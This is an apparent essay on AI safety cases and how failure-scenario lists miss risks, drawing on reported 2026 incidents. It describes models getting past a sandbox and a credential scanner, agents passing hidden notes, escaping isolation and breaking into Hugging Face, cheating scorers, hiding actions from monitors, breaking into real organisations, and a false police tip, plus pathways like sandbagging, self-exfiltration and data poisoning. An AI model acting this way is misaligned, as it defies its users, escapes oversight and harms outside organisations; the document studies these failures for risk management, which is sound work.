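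In one test, the model had to improve a public benchmark for training small language models. Its users told it to post the results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions asked for a submission on a public website. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, spending an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then publishing its work. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a credential, so the model disguised the credential and tried again, openly explaining that this was to get past the scanner.

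OpenAI's tests before internal use had missed this behaviour. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks. It also built a monitor that follows a whole session, because a series of steps can be unacceptable even if each step looks acceptable. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed actions to be low severity. It then restored limited access.

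OpenAI had evidently thought of escapes, since it had built a sandbox, but it had not allowed for how hard a model might try. Fukushima's planners had similarly considered a tsunami but assumed too small a wave. Persistence can greatly raise the odds of an escape. If each attempt to get past a barrier has a one-in-1,000 chance of success, a model that makes 500 independent attempts has a 39% chance of getting through. The real figure could be higher, because a capable model learns from its failures.

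### Agents that found each other

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes an incident that began with tests of how well the company's models could find and exploit security flaws. The agents worked in isolated environments with no direct internet access, but they could download software packages through an internal service. They used that service to communicate with each other and to get out of their environments.

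OpenAI could have stopped the sequence at several points:

- In May, agents in training runs began leaving each other notes on the service. Late that month some of them used a flaw in it to reach the internet, and around the same time an internal team noticed notes and forbidden internet access.
- On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a cyber test but advised that the test need not stop.
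- On July 4, heavy traffic from the agents made the service crash. Responders found that someone had taken control of it as an administrator, so they took it offline and made repairs. Cyber tests resumed on July 7.
- On July 8, agents found a new way to leave notes and reach the internet. They broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13, looking for answers to the test.
- On July 16, Hugging Face disclosed the breach. OpenAI connected it to its own agents on July 20.

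Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described these as signs the company had missed or failed to act on.

OpenAI had anticipated part of the scenario. Its controls were meant to prevent uncontrolled outside connections and visits to prohibited destinations, and to show which model was responsible for which traffic. They were not designed to handle agents on separate tasks pooling what they learned. A control map of the kind STPA uses would probably show the package service as a supplier of software, and an analyst would have no reason to draw a line connecting two agents with unrelated tasks.

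For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the agents' behaviour. In his summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents using the unsanctioned message board between July 7 and 13. Within four hours, the agents had worked out a way to cheat on any task in the test, and they then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it.

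OpenAI calls the incident an outlier, caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that led other agents astray. Two of those three factors were routine, though the combination may have been new. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. It would have been reasonable to predict that an agent with an impossible task and plenty of time would start testing the limits of its environment.

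The third ingredient had also appeared earlier, in training. OpenAI found that agents had sometimes improvised ways to communicate and that the training had reinforced the habit. Over one run, the more serious exchanges, such as sharing data with agents that weren't supposed to have it, became much more common. A reviewer who read only the design of the July test would not have learned this.

Cooperation among separate agents was probably not on the list in April, but OpenAI's staff had seen it by June. The company writes that the leaders responsible for incident response were not aware of the message board or its significance. By then, instead of more imagination, the company needed a way to add one team's odd observation to the list and someone with a duty to reassess the tests after each addition.

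### Safety tests that caused harm

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The models had instructions to find secret information on another machine in a fictional network. The prompt said they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner had left a connection open.

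The false statement in the prompt did more damage than the open connection would have done alone, because it suggested that every company the models encountered was part of the exercise. One misunderstanding therefore weakened both the network isolation and the effect of safety training, while the usual filters and misuse monitoring were off. This closely resembles the flood at Fukushima, except that here the developer had removed some of the safeguards in advance.

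Anthropic found no sign that any of the models was pursuing a goal of its own. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. By the end of August, it had added two alignment problems to its explanation. The models explained away evidence that the internet was real, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. The August explanation is better supported, because the models responded differently to similar evidence. Opus 4.7 recognised that it was acting on real systems and carried on, whereas a newer research model eventually stopped. The UK AI Security Institute had also reported that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after testers deliberately gave it access, so preventing accidental access would not have been enough.

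Anthropic missed this during a company-wide effort to harden its defences. The effort began in April, and the company reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic later wrote that the effort had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. They were missed because a test environment with only invented companies and no sensitive data looks harmless if one considers what a thief could take from it rather than what the agent inside could reach.

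Monitoring was also sparse. By rud.is's reading, all these incidents happened on a surface where Anthropic's monitors sampled 0.2% of the traffic. If a run consisted of 100 actions and each had an independent 0.2% chance of being sampled, 82% of such runs would have no actions sampled. Even a sampled action might look harmless without the actions around it.

### Small harms without intent

In October 2026 Anthropic reported more unintended actions by Claude, this time on live websites, some of which belonged to government agencies. According to Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, Claude exploited basic software flaws, submitted forms and bypassed restrictions on public data. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to persistence, meaning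 that Claude worked around a restriction when it couldn't finish a task as given. At least one case came from a researcher's ordinary use of the model, not from a test.

The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, which was practising on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder, it sent the Philadelphia police a tip: "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area." The model seems to have been inventing example text rather than trying to deceive anyone. Its prompt was in effect a short list of things that could go wrong. It prohibited steps such as logging in or sharing personal information, but left out submitting forms.

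The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic discovered it 72 days later and says none of the cases in the report had much real-world impact.

No catastrophic-risk report would list a false tip to the police, and Anthropic's August report excludes honest errors anyway. The scenario was left out because it fell outside the report's scope, not because it was overlooked or judged unlikely. That exclusion is defensible for a report about catastrophes, but the false tip came from working around an obstacle instead of stopping, and the same behaviour led OpenAI's agents from an impossible task to another company's servers. A developer that leaves small cases out of its report loses the most easily obtained evidence about catastrophic ones.

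### Unlisted, underrated or excluded

| Case | What the organisation had anticipated | What went wrong with the list |
|---|---|---|
| Fukushima | A tsunami of about six metres | Listed, but too mild |
| Anthropic's feedback platforms | People seeking help with weapons | The surface was missing |
| OpenAI's long-running model | A model meeting the limits of its sandbox | Listed, but with too little persistence |
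| Hugging Face | A test agent connecting to the outside | Cooperation among agents was missing, and staff who saw it did not get it added |
| Anthropic's cyber tests | Attacks on invented companies in a sealed environment | The surface was missing, because the environment seemed to hold nothing worth protecting |
| Anthropic's October cases | Catastrophic harm | Excluded by the boundary |

These gaps need different fixes. If a surface is missing, the developer needs a better inventory of the places where its models run. If a scenario is too mild, the developer should ask at what point each safeguard would stop working, because finding more scenarios won't help. If staff have already seen the problem, the developer needs a reporting rule.

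In most of the AI cases, someone had thought of the general danger. Developers knew that people might seek weapons and that agents might leave a sandbox, but they overlooked particular places, levels of effort and combinations. This suggests that methods that work through a system in a fixed order, which are good at finding such particulars, would help more than lists of broad headings. The heading "Model escapes containment", for example, would have covered several of these incidents without helping anyone prevent them.

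### Models that respond to the safeguards

Unlike a reactor pump, an AI model might behave better when it is being tested, which creates failure scenarios that the older industries rarely had to consider.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and disagreed mainly with how much the report said the alignment tests could detect. METR thought the model's ability to recognise a test might have weakened the results. It also noted some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more.

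Anthropic has deliberately created a model with this problem. Mowshowitz describes how the company trained an early version of Opus 4.8 to seek rewards by cheating. When researchers presented a task as a test for cheating, the model cheated significantly less. When they told it that they would check for cheating, it often tried to hide its actions or override the monitor. The same model could therefore look honest in one test and deceptive in another, depending on what it had learned about the safeguard.

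OpenAI's agents showed a cruder form of this behaviour. They tried to make the scoring system accept their cheats and to alter the records of their own work. None of the attempts that OpenAI observed changed the logs its monitors use, and there was little sign that the agents were trying to deceive human reviewers. Their written reasoning described the deception explicitly, so a monitor that read it could have caught them. But using a monitor in training can teach models to evade it, so Anthropic modified its new escape detector before using it in training.

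Models may also be able to work out what monitoring misses. Anthropic acknowledges that its internal monitoring leaves out some uses, and that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict which ones. When Anthropic asked its models, including Mythos 5, to guess the monitoring's most important weaknesses, they didn't name these gaps. This is reassuring about those models, provided they answered honestly.

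A safeguard's failure rate is therefore not fixed. An analyst who adds a monitor should also list a scenario in which the agent changes its behaviour because of the monitor.

### A short record, incompletely read

New systems also lack the operating history that would expose gaps in a list. The cyber incidents involved four Claude models within about seven months: an early Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and a research prototype. Nuclear engineers in the 1970s had only 700 reactor-years of experience, but their reactors had stayed much the same.

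Existing records may also be wrong. Anthropic first used an AI agent to search the transcripts, and that search missed a set in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic noticed these in August while preparing material for METR, and found a fourth incident among them. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that in this incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's system in January. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts.

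The number of known incidents rose from zero to four in about two months, although all four had happened before the search began. Six bad runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but nobody should use that as a failure rate. Rep. Casar's office complained that Anthropic hadn't fully explained which models, tests and period the runs covered, or whether it could now rule out further incidents.

This weakens the argument that Kaplan and Garrick offered for the "other" category, in which years without a surprise count as evidence that surprises are rare. Those years show only that nobody detected a surprise. An aircraft crash or a burst pipe is hard to miss, but a copied file or a false form can go unnoticed in a log for months. The example company's 6,000 experiments without a theft implied an upper limit of one theft in 2,000 experiments. If its logs would reveal only half of all thefts, the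 limit doubles to one in 1,000.

### New lines for the example company

The example company can use these incidents as prompts. None of the following was among its 20 candidates:

| Cause of the omission | New candidate |
|---|---|
| No operating history | The agent has already copied some weights, and the evidence sits unread in an old log |
| Changing capabilities | An upgraded agent tries 500 ways around a network barrier where the old one tried once |
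| Surfaces outside the product | A researcher with a deadline runs the agent on a personal cloud account |
| Testing as a hazard | An outside testing firm leaves its copy of the agent connected to the internet |
| Harm without intent | The agent practises on a supplier's website and places a real order worth $2 million |
| Interactions among agents | Agents on separate experiments leave each other notes in a shared results folder |
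| A model that responds to safeguards | The agent learns which commands cause alerts and splits a copy into commands that don't |

The notes in the shared folder undermine the company's earlier estimate the most. With monthly tests, a network route that an engineer leaves open stays open for half a month on average, and the agent runs about 500 experiments in that time. At one harmful attempt per 1,000 experiments, the company would expect 0.5 harmful attempts on average before someone closes the route. But the company reached that figure by assuming that nothing carries over from one experiment to the next. If the first agent to find the route leaves a note and others act on it, one open route could lead to hundreds of attempts, and the reviewers and the monitor would have to stop every one.

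## Arguing that the list is complete enough

The incidents of 2026 revealed seven scenarios that the example company's analysts had missed, and a reviewer will reasonably ask how many more there are. The company can't answer by adding entries, because the claim that nothing else matters is about scenarios that aren't on the list, however long it gets.

Even industries with long experience get this claim wrong. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) says that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to check that a system meets its safety requirements. It traces all the failures to an earlier step, in which engineers confirm that the requirements cover every hazard, and gives the 737 MAX as a typical case.

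A safety case can rely on the weaker claim that the missing scenarios add little risk compared with the limit the company has promised to meet. No single method establishes even this claim, but several partly support it.

### Dividing up every possibility

A company can make a list complete by logic alone. For example, weights are stolen either through a network connection or in some other way. These two branches cover every theft, but only because the second is vague enough to include both a disk in someone's bag and methods nobody has thought of. Critch and Russell's taxonomy, which has a place for every societal harm, has the same limitation.

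Such a division is still useful if the company can guard against every scenario in a branch without identifying them all. If all outside connections pass through one gateway, engineers can watch the gateway without listing every reason data might leave. Dividing thefts into deliberate and accidental ones is just as exhaustive, but it doesn't help engineers decide what to watch.

A branch with few entries may be one that nobody has explored. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that where they found few problems in their own survey, the area may be too poorly understood for anyone to state the problems clearly. A reviewer should therefore look hard at the shortest branches, especially since the fault-tree experiments suggest that readers rarely notice a missing branch.

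### What two teams can reveal about what both missed

Capture–recapture, a method biologists use to estimate the size of animal populations, also works for estimating the number of failure scenarios. Biologists catch some animals, tag them, release them and catch a second batch. If half of the second batch have tags, the first batch was probably about half of the population.

Suppose the example company's security team finds 20 scenarios and its operations team, working separately, finds 15. Ten are on both lists. The operations team found half of the security team's scenarios, so if it finds half of all scenarios, its 15 are half of the total:

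estimated total = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together the teams found 25 different scenarios, which leaves about five unlisted.

Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006), in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, tried this on real hazard logs. Two contractors were competing to supply the British Ministry of Defence with equipment for a land vehicle. Independent safety auditors compared their logs halfway through the assessment and again at the end. These figures leave out optional features that the customer later dropped:

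| Hazards | Halfway | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor 1 | 45 | 40 |
| Contractor 2 | 33 | 41 |
| Found by both | 22 | 35 |
| Found by either | 56 | 46 |
| Estimated total | 68 | 47 |

The estimated number of hazards that neither contractor had found fell from about 12 to one. But both worked to the same standard and used HAZOP, checklists and experience of similar projects, so they may also have come to miss the same hazards.

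The calculation depends on deciding which entries match. One contractor wrote "human error" where the other had three entries, including inadequate training. If the example company's analysts overlook two of the ten matches, the estimated total rises from 30 to 37.5.

Shared blind spots have the opposite effect and are harder to detect. Suppose there are really 60 scenarios, of which 12 are easy to find and 48 are hard:

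| | Scenarios that exist | Security team finds | Operations team finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 12 | 12 | 9 | 9 |
| Hard | 48 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| All | 60 | 20 | 15 | 10 |

The teams report the same totals as before, so the estimate is still 30, but 35 scenarios are missing instead of five. Nearly all the overlap comes from the easy scenarios, which makes both teams look more thorough than they are. If the company knew which scenarios were hard, it could estimate those separately as 8 × 6 / 1 = 48, but that figure depends on a single match, and a second match would halve it. If both teams work from a map that omits a whole platform, the scenarios on that platform don't affect the calculation.

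The teams should therefore differ in their methods and sources of information as well as their members. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) argues that HAZOP, fault trees and standard probabilistic risk assessment all rest on assumptions about the causes of accidents that are no longer complete. Two teams that use only these tools could miss the same causes. More teams would help too. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* reports that with fewer than four inspectors, no model was accurate enough, and the models substantially underestimated the number of remaining defects.

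An estimate of 30 is best read as a minimum. A small overlap between careful teams is good evidence that the list is incomplete, but even a large overlap is only weak evidence of completeness. The method also counts a spoiled experiment and a stolen model as one scenario each, so it doesn't measure how much risk the missing scenarios carry.

### Counting new kinds of failure in tests

A company can also use the system's own behaviour to estimate what the list is missing. I. J. Good published a method in 1953 that estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind as the share of past observations that were the only one of their kind. Suppose the example agent's 6,000 experiments include 40 kinds of minor failure, 12 of which happened only once. The chance that the next experiment produces a new kind is about 12/6,000, or 0.2%. At 1,000 experiments a month, the company should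 expect about two new kinds of failure in the next month.

If a developer keeps checking this figure and stops testing when it looks good, the figure will tend to look better than it should. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) introduces an upper limit that stays valid however often the developer checks. The researchers tried it on records of about 5,000 sessions with coding agents, in which they distinguished 538 kinds of failure. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to show with 95% confidence that the next session had less than a 10% chance of revealing a new kind.

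This gives developers a rule for when to stop that is based on data rather than imagination. But a 10% rate of surprises per session is still high, and a rare disaster hardly affects the figure because the method weighs failures by how often they happen. The test tasks must also match real use or differ from it in a known way, which is hard to guarantee if an agent behaves differently when it recognises a test. Someone also has to recognise each failure. Using a cheaper automated judge for most sessions cut the number that needed an authoritative label to 896, but raised the number of sessions to 8,943.

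### Searching for reasons why the claim is false

A defeater is a specific reason why a claim in a safety case might be false. "The list may be incomplete" applies to every list and gives nobody anything to check. "Researchers run the agent on personal cloud accounts" is a defeater, because someone can look at the accounts. For the example company, a search might begin with these:

| Possible defeater | How to check it |
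|---|---|
| Both teams used a network map that omits some computers | Give a third team the connection logs without the map |
| The analysts dropped a scenario because they trusted the monitor | Read the record of removed scenarios and the reasons |
| The agent hides some behaviour during tests | Compare its tests with records of ordinary work |
| Someone has already seen an unlisted failure | Interview the night-shift staff and read their messages |

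The company can refute a defeater with evidence or change the list to deal with it. If it can do neither, it should leave the defeater in the safety case as an open doubt and claim less. A reviewer often learns more from these open doubts than from a long record of refuted ones.

Bloomfield and Rushby want a safety case to give "indefeasible" assurance, which roughly means that no remaining doubt could overturn its main claim. That is a reasonable aim, but a search that finds no missing scenarios shows only that certain people found none in the time they had. The reviewer should ask who searched, how long they had and what they stood to gain by finding something. Clymer and colleagues' idea of paying testers more the more they weaken the safety case would work here too. Otherwise the search can turn into what Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety", an exercise that confirms a decision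 the company has already made.

### Scenarios held back as a test

Machine-learning researchers keep some data out of training to test a model on examples it hasn't seen. A company can do the same with scenarios. This is useful because, according to *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), an analysis of 210 benchmarks, systems optimised for anticipated risks often remain vulnerable to unanticipated ones.

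The example company could give its engineers the security team's 20 scenarios and have a reviewer hold back the five that only the operations team found. Once the engineers finish the safeguards, the reviewer acts out those five with dummy files. These five scenarios are a fair substitute for unknown ones because one competent team has already missed them.

If the safeguards stop all five, the result is encouraging, but the failure rate could still be as high as 45%. It would take about 30 successes without a failure to bring that limit down to 10%. The company can use each scenario only once, because the engineers will fix whatever failed and the scenario will no longer be a surprise. Incidents at other companies are a good source of replacements, provided the engineers haven't already designed for them.

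The test is unavoidably biased because it includes only scenarios that somebody thought of, and those that everyone missed may be harder to stop.

### Safeguards that work whatever the cause

A safeguard is most likely to stop an unlisted scenario if it doesn't have to recognise the scenario. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how nuclear plants set limits on pressure, temperature and coolant flow instead of sensing everything that happens in the core. A protection system can then act on high pressure whether the cause is a broken pump, an operator's mistake or something new.

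Suppose the example company's weights take up one terabyte, and its gateway allows a total of two gigabytes of outgoing data a day. Copying the weights out would take 500 days, no matter who did it or why. The limit would slow even the theft in small pieces. A compressed copy would take less time, so the company should base the limit on the size of the smallest useful copy.

With such a limit, the company no longer has to list every reason for a theft, but it still has to list every way out, because the limit doesn't stop someone from carrying out a disk in a bag. The limit also doesn't protect against corrupted training data or an injured contractor, so each kind of loss needs its own general safeguard. Still, the list has only three kinds of loss, and people can check those and a few ways out more thoroughly than an open-ended set of scenarios.

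### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose a safety case concludes that the chance of a disaster is one in a million. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance of disaster if the argument is sound. With X for the disaster and A for a sound argument, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

If there is a 1% chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster if it does, then:

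P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011

The total risk is about 1.1 in 100,000, or 11 times the stated risk. The possible flaw accounts for 91% of it, so even perfect safeguards against every listed scenario would lower the total by only about 9%.

Ord and colleagues offer some evidence that a 1% chance of a flaw is not unreasonably high. One statistical model suggests that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. In hospitals, where mistakes can be fatal, about 1% to 2% of drug administrations involve a dose error. An American particle collider ran for five years before two researchers noticed and corrected a significant flaw in its safety argument. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) is more pessimistic, and suggests that the chance of an error in the Large Hadron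 Collider's safety assessment is something like one in ten or one in 100.

A safety case can be flawed because its list of failure scenarios is incomplete. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of four to eight megatons and got 15. They understood the physics but had left one reaction, involving lithium-7, out of their model.

The obvious reply is that the 1% and the one in 1,000 are themselves guesses. Ord and colleagues agree that both terms are very difficult to estimate, and that we have very little idea what value to give the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. The choice matters a great deal:

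| Chance of a flaw | Chance of disaster if there is one | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 1.1 in a million |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1.1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |

The company therefore can't use the formula to calculate its risk, but can use it to work out what it would have to argue to defend a claim of one in a million. If the chance of a flaw is 1%, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below one in 10,000, or the flaw alone will contribute more than one in a million. The company needs reasons to believe the chance is that low, and one of the few available is a safeguard that works whatever the cause.

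A separate argument for the same conclusion makes it less likely that all the arguments are wrong. Ord and colleagues praise a study of the Large Hadron Collider for doing this. The study argued that any black holes would decay, that if they didn't, they couldn't shed their electric charge, and that if this was also wrong, the survival of certain dense stars showed that they would grow too slowly to matter. The example company could argue that the agent doesn't attempt thefts, and separately that an attempt would fail, but the two arguments must not depend on the same network map.

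### How nuclear regulators handle omissions

The NRC calls this problem "completeness uncertainty". Its *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (NUREG-1855; Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes between omissions that the analysts know about and those they don't. It gives the example of a plant that has no earthquake analysis. The operator can add the analysis or use a deliberately pessimistic calculation to show that the omission doesn't matter.

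Such calculations can't cover omissions that nobody knows about, so the guidance leaves those to other methods, such as safety margins. It also calls for monitoring, feedback and corrective action. Reviewers demand more justification as a plant's estimated risk approaches the acceptable limit, and less if the risk is no more than a tenth of that limit.

Suppose the example company promises no more than one theft in 100 years, or 0.01 a year. Its estimate of 0.006 meets the limit, but one unlisted scenario that added about the same risk again would put the total over it. With an estimate of 0.001, the total would stay within the limit even if the unlisted scenarios had nine times the risk of all the listed ones combined.

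Whether that is enough room depends on how much is missing. Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, propose to estimate this from the record of similar systems. They add a branch for unknown causes to the fault tree and calculate its probability as

P(unknown) = (P(total) − P(known)) / (1 − P(known))

Suppose an analysis of a new rocket finds a failure rate of one in 1,000 launches, while experience with other rockets suggests one in 200. The analysts would then assign about one in 250 to the branch for unknown causes, four times the risk they found. This is a realistic correction. Everett and Dezfuli note that early analyses of the Space Shuttle identified only a small fraction of the risk that later came to light.

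AI developers have a much poorer record to draw on, but they should be able to do better than to leave a branch empty, which amounts to estimating it at zero.

### The objection that AI frameworks are overconfident

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, makes the strongest case against relying on lists. It appeared in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) but presents only their own views. They examined frameworks that five AI companies issued between December 2023 and March 2025. They argue that the companies identified individual risks but did not estimate the total risk. Dealing with every pathway a company knows of doesn't limit the risk from pathways it doesn't know of, and a capable adversary will look for those.

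The best example from Collman and colleagues is Anthropic's policy of March 2025, in which the company promised a compelling case that none of the threats it had not evaluated posed substantial risk. The same policy left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because the company didn't yet understand them well enough. Collman and colleagues point out that not understanding a risk is no reason to think it is small. They want companies to publish numbers for the total risk, including unknown risks, and for the risk they are willing to accept. These numbers can be guesses, as long as the companies update them.

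Some of this is out of date. OpenAI now estimates the probability of harm in three of its four categories, and Anthropic's risk reports give overall ratings, though in words rather than numbers. When Anthropic raised its February rating from "very low" to "low", readers couldn't tell whether that meant twice the risk or 50 times as much.

The best argument against putting a number on unknown risks is that it would look like a measurement without being one, and a company that wants to release a model would be tempted to guess low. NUREG-1855 doesn't require one for unknown omissions. A developer could follow the nuclear example by keeping well below its limits, giving a model access in small steps, and stopping at the first surprise.

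This reply is right about measurement, but a company must still make a judgement. If it goes ahead, it has already decided that the unlisted risk is acceptable, and choosing a tenfold margin assumes something about how large that risk is. Publishing a wide range, with reasons, would let others challenge the assumption. The reply is weakest for irreversible losses, because monitoring and correction may come too late. Collman and colleagues worry most about one such loss, human extinction.

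### What should reopen the list

Part of the case for completeness is a promise to keep looking. In the safety-case tradition that Feakins and colleagues describe, engineers maintain the case until the system goes out of use. A company therefore needs to decide in advance which events will reopen its list:

| Event | Example | What to reconsider |
|---|---|---|
| New capability | The agent reconstructs another team's model, after failing in 500 trials | Every scenario dropped because the agent lacked a skill |
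| New surface | Contractors get access through a phone app | Which safeguards run there |
| New safeguard | Engineers add the limit on outgoing data | How the limit could fail or cause harm |
| Incident | Another company's agents pool what they have learned | Whether the same could happen here, and how much else is missing |
| Near miss | Isolation blocks a copy that a reviewer approved | The reviewers' miss rate |
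| Failed assumption | A weekly test finds two open routes in six months | Every estimate that uses the old rate |

A new safeguard is the easiest of these to overlook, because the company adds it to reduce risk. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of adding a fire-suppression system to an aircraft's electronics bay. Engineers then have to consider what happens if the system fails, and they repeat the analysis until they find no new hazards. Similarly, if the limit on outgoing data delays an urgent backup, an engineer might create an exception that the agent can use.

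The EU code of practice comes closest to this table. A developer must update its report on a model when it has reason to think that something has materially undermined the justification in that report. The code's examples include serious incidents, near misses, and changes in the model's capabilities or use. A developer must normally also provide an update at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. California's SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks once a year and to publish material changes within 30 days. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, but the law doesn't require them to revisit a scenario list afterwards.

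The example company's existing expiry conditions cover most new capabilities and surfaces but not the other four events, so the company should add those four. Near misses alone would reopen the list about every two months, because isolation blocks nearly six approved copies a year. To keep this manageable, the company can have a named person decide within 30 days whether an event changes the list or an estimate. Under such a deadline, OpenAI would have had to make that decision about the agents' notes to each other before the break-in at Hugging Face.

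## A published list examined: Anthropic's misalignment pathways, 2025–2026

Anthropic has published several versions of a list of "pathways", the failure scenarios through which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe. The list had nine entries in 2025 and has had eight in 2026. Over the same period, the company's rating of the risk has risen from "very low" to "low".

### Nine pathways in 2025

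The first version appeared in the *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which Anthropic (2025) finished in October of that year. According to the summary of Bowman's (2025) talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, the analysis took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people. It concerned Claude Opus 4, working mainly inside Anthropic or a major government, where the company thought the model could do the most damage.

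| No. in 2025 | Pathway | What the model would do | No. in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Diffuse sandbagging | Do slightly worse work across a lot of safety research | 1 |
| 2 | Targeted sabotage of safety research | Spoil particular experiments or results | 2 |
| 3 | Code backdoors | Hide a flaw in the company's software for a later misaligned model to use | 3 |
| 4 | Data poisoning | Tamper with training data so that later models turn out misaligned | 4 |
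| 5 | Leaks | Reveal the company's secrets in order to damage it | Dropped |
| 6 | Self-exfiltration | Copy its own weights out and run itself elsewhere | 5 |
| 7 | Rogue internal deployment | Keep an unauthorised copy of itself running inside the company | 6 |
| 8 | Sabotage at other AI developers | Spoil research at another well-resourced AI company | 7 |
| 9 | Sabotage in governments | Distort decisions within a major government | 8 |

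For each pathway, Anthropic asked how much reassurance came from the model's limited abilities, its goals, the company's chance of catching it, and anything specific to that pathway. Much of the reassurance came from three general claims about Opus 4: it made clear errors on tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work, it could not reliably hide what it was doing, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

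One test of the second claim gave the model an ordinary task and a secret harmful one. When Opus 4 wrote out its reasoning, it could never avoid mentioning the secret task. Anthropic said it was not highly confident that such tests had brought out the model's full ability.

These claims are more reassuring about some pathways than others. An unreliable model that gives itself away would struggle to keep a copy of itself running for weeks. It might still carry out a harmful act that takes one step, and Anthropic said its evidence was less reassuring about one-off actions.

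### The pathway that disappeared

A leak can be a single action. Anthropic wrote in the pilot that leaks were the pathway it was least able to rule out and the one furthest from direct catastrophic harm. The second point is the most likely reason Anthropic dropped them.

This is a fair reason to give leaks a low priority, but a weak reason to remove them from the list. Poisoned data and undermined safety research also cause harm indirectly, through later models, and both are still listed. A leak could have similar effects if a thief learned from it how the company protects its weights.

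Anthropic might instead regard leaks as a milder form of self-exfiltration, but self-exfiltration could not serve as the bounding scenario for both, because a bounding scenario has to be at least as hard to stop as the others in its group. To exfiltrate itself, a model must move a very large file and then find computers to run on, whereas a secret fits in one message. A limit on outgoing data that stopped self-exfiltration would let that message through.

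By the standard set earlier for removing scenarios, the record should include the reason for dropping leaks and the events that would return them to the list, such as giving a model access to the company's security plans.

### How the August 2026 report divides the risk

By August 2026 the list applied to far more capable models. Anthropic based its misalignment analysis on Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. Mowshowitz reports that Model 2 found the root cause of 62.8% of the problems in CoBench, a test built from problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved, even though the test leaves out those that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, solves reliably. A company can't argue that a model this capable lacks the skill to carry out a long plan.

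Anthropic therefore needed a new argument for much the same list. The pilot had about 17 pages on individual pathways. The August report has about two pages of pathway-specific assessments, and most of its misalignment chapter is about the models in general.

The August argument starts by defining its subject. Mowshowitz quotes the definition, under which a computation inside a model is misaligned if it meets two conditions:

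- A reasonable person who fully understood it would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.
- It influences the model's output, or plausibly could.

A hidden scheme therefore counts even if the answer on the screen looks harmless. The total risk R is the catastrophic harm to be expected from all such computations after the safeguards have done their work. Anthropic splits it into three parts:

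R = R_listed + R_unlisted + R_engineered

R_listed is the risk from misalignment that arises by itself and does harm through one of the eight pathways. R_unlisted is the risk from misalignment that arises by itself and does harm in any other way. R_engineered is the risk from misalignment that a person or an AI system introduced on purpose.

The listed risk then splits again:

R_listed = R_known + R_pervasive + R_context

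Misalignment is "known" if there is reason to think it exists. Unknown misalignment is "pervasive" if it appears across a broad range of situations, and "context-dependent" if it appears only in conditions narrow enough that training and testing could have missed them. For example, a model that did poor work on all safety research would be pervasively misaligned, while one that did so only when the research concerned its own replacement would have context-dependent misalignment.

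Each of these terms is a product of three factors:

risk = P(the misalignment exists) × (expected harm if it does) × (share of that harm the safeguards fail to prevent)

Anthropic fills in the factors with words rather than numbers, and a separate claim supports nearly every rating:

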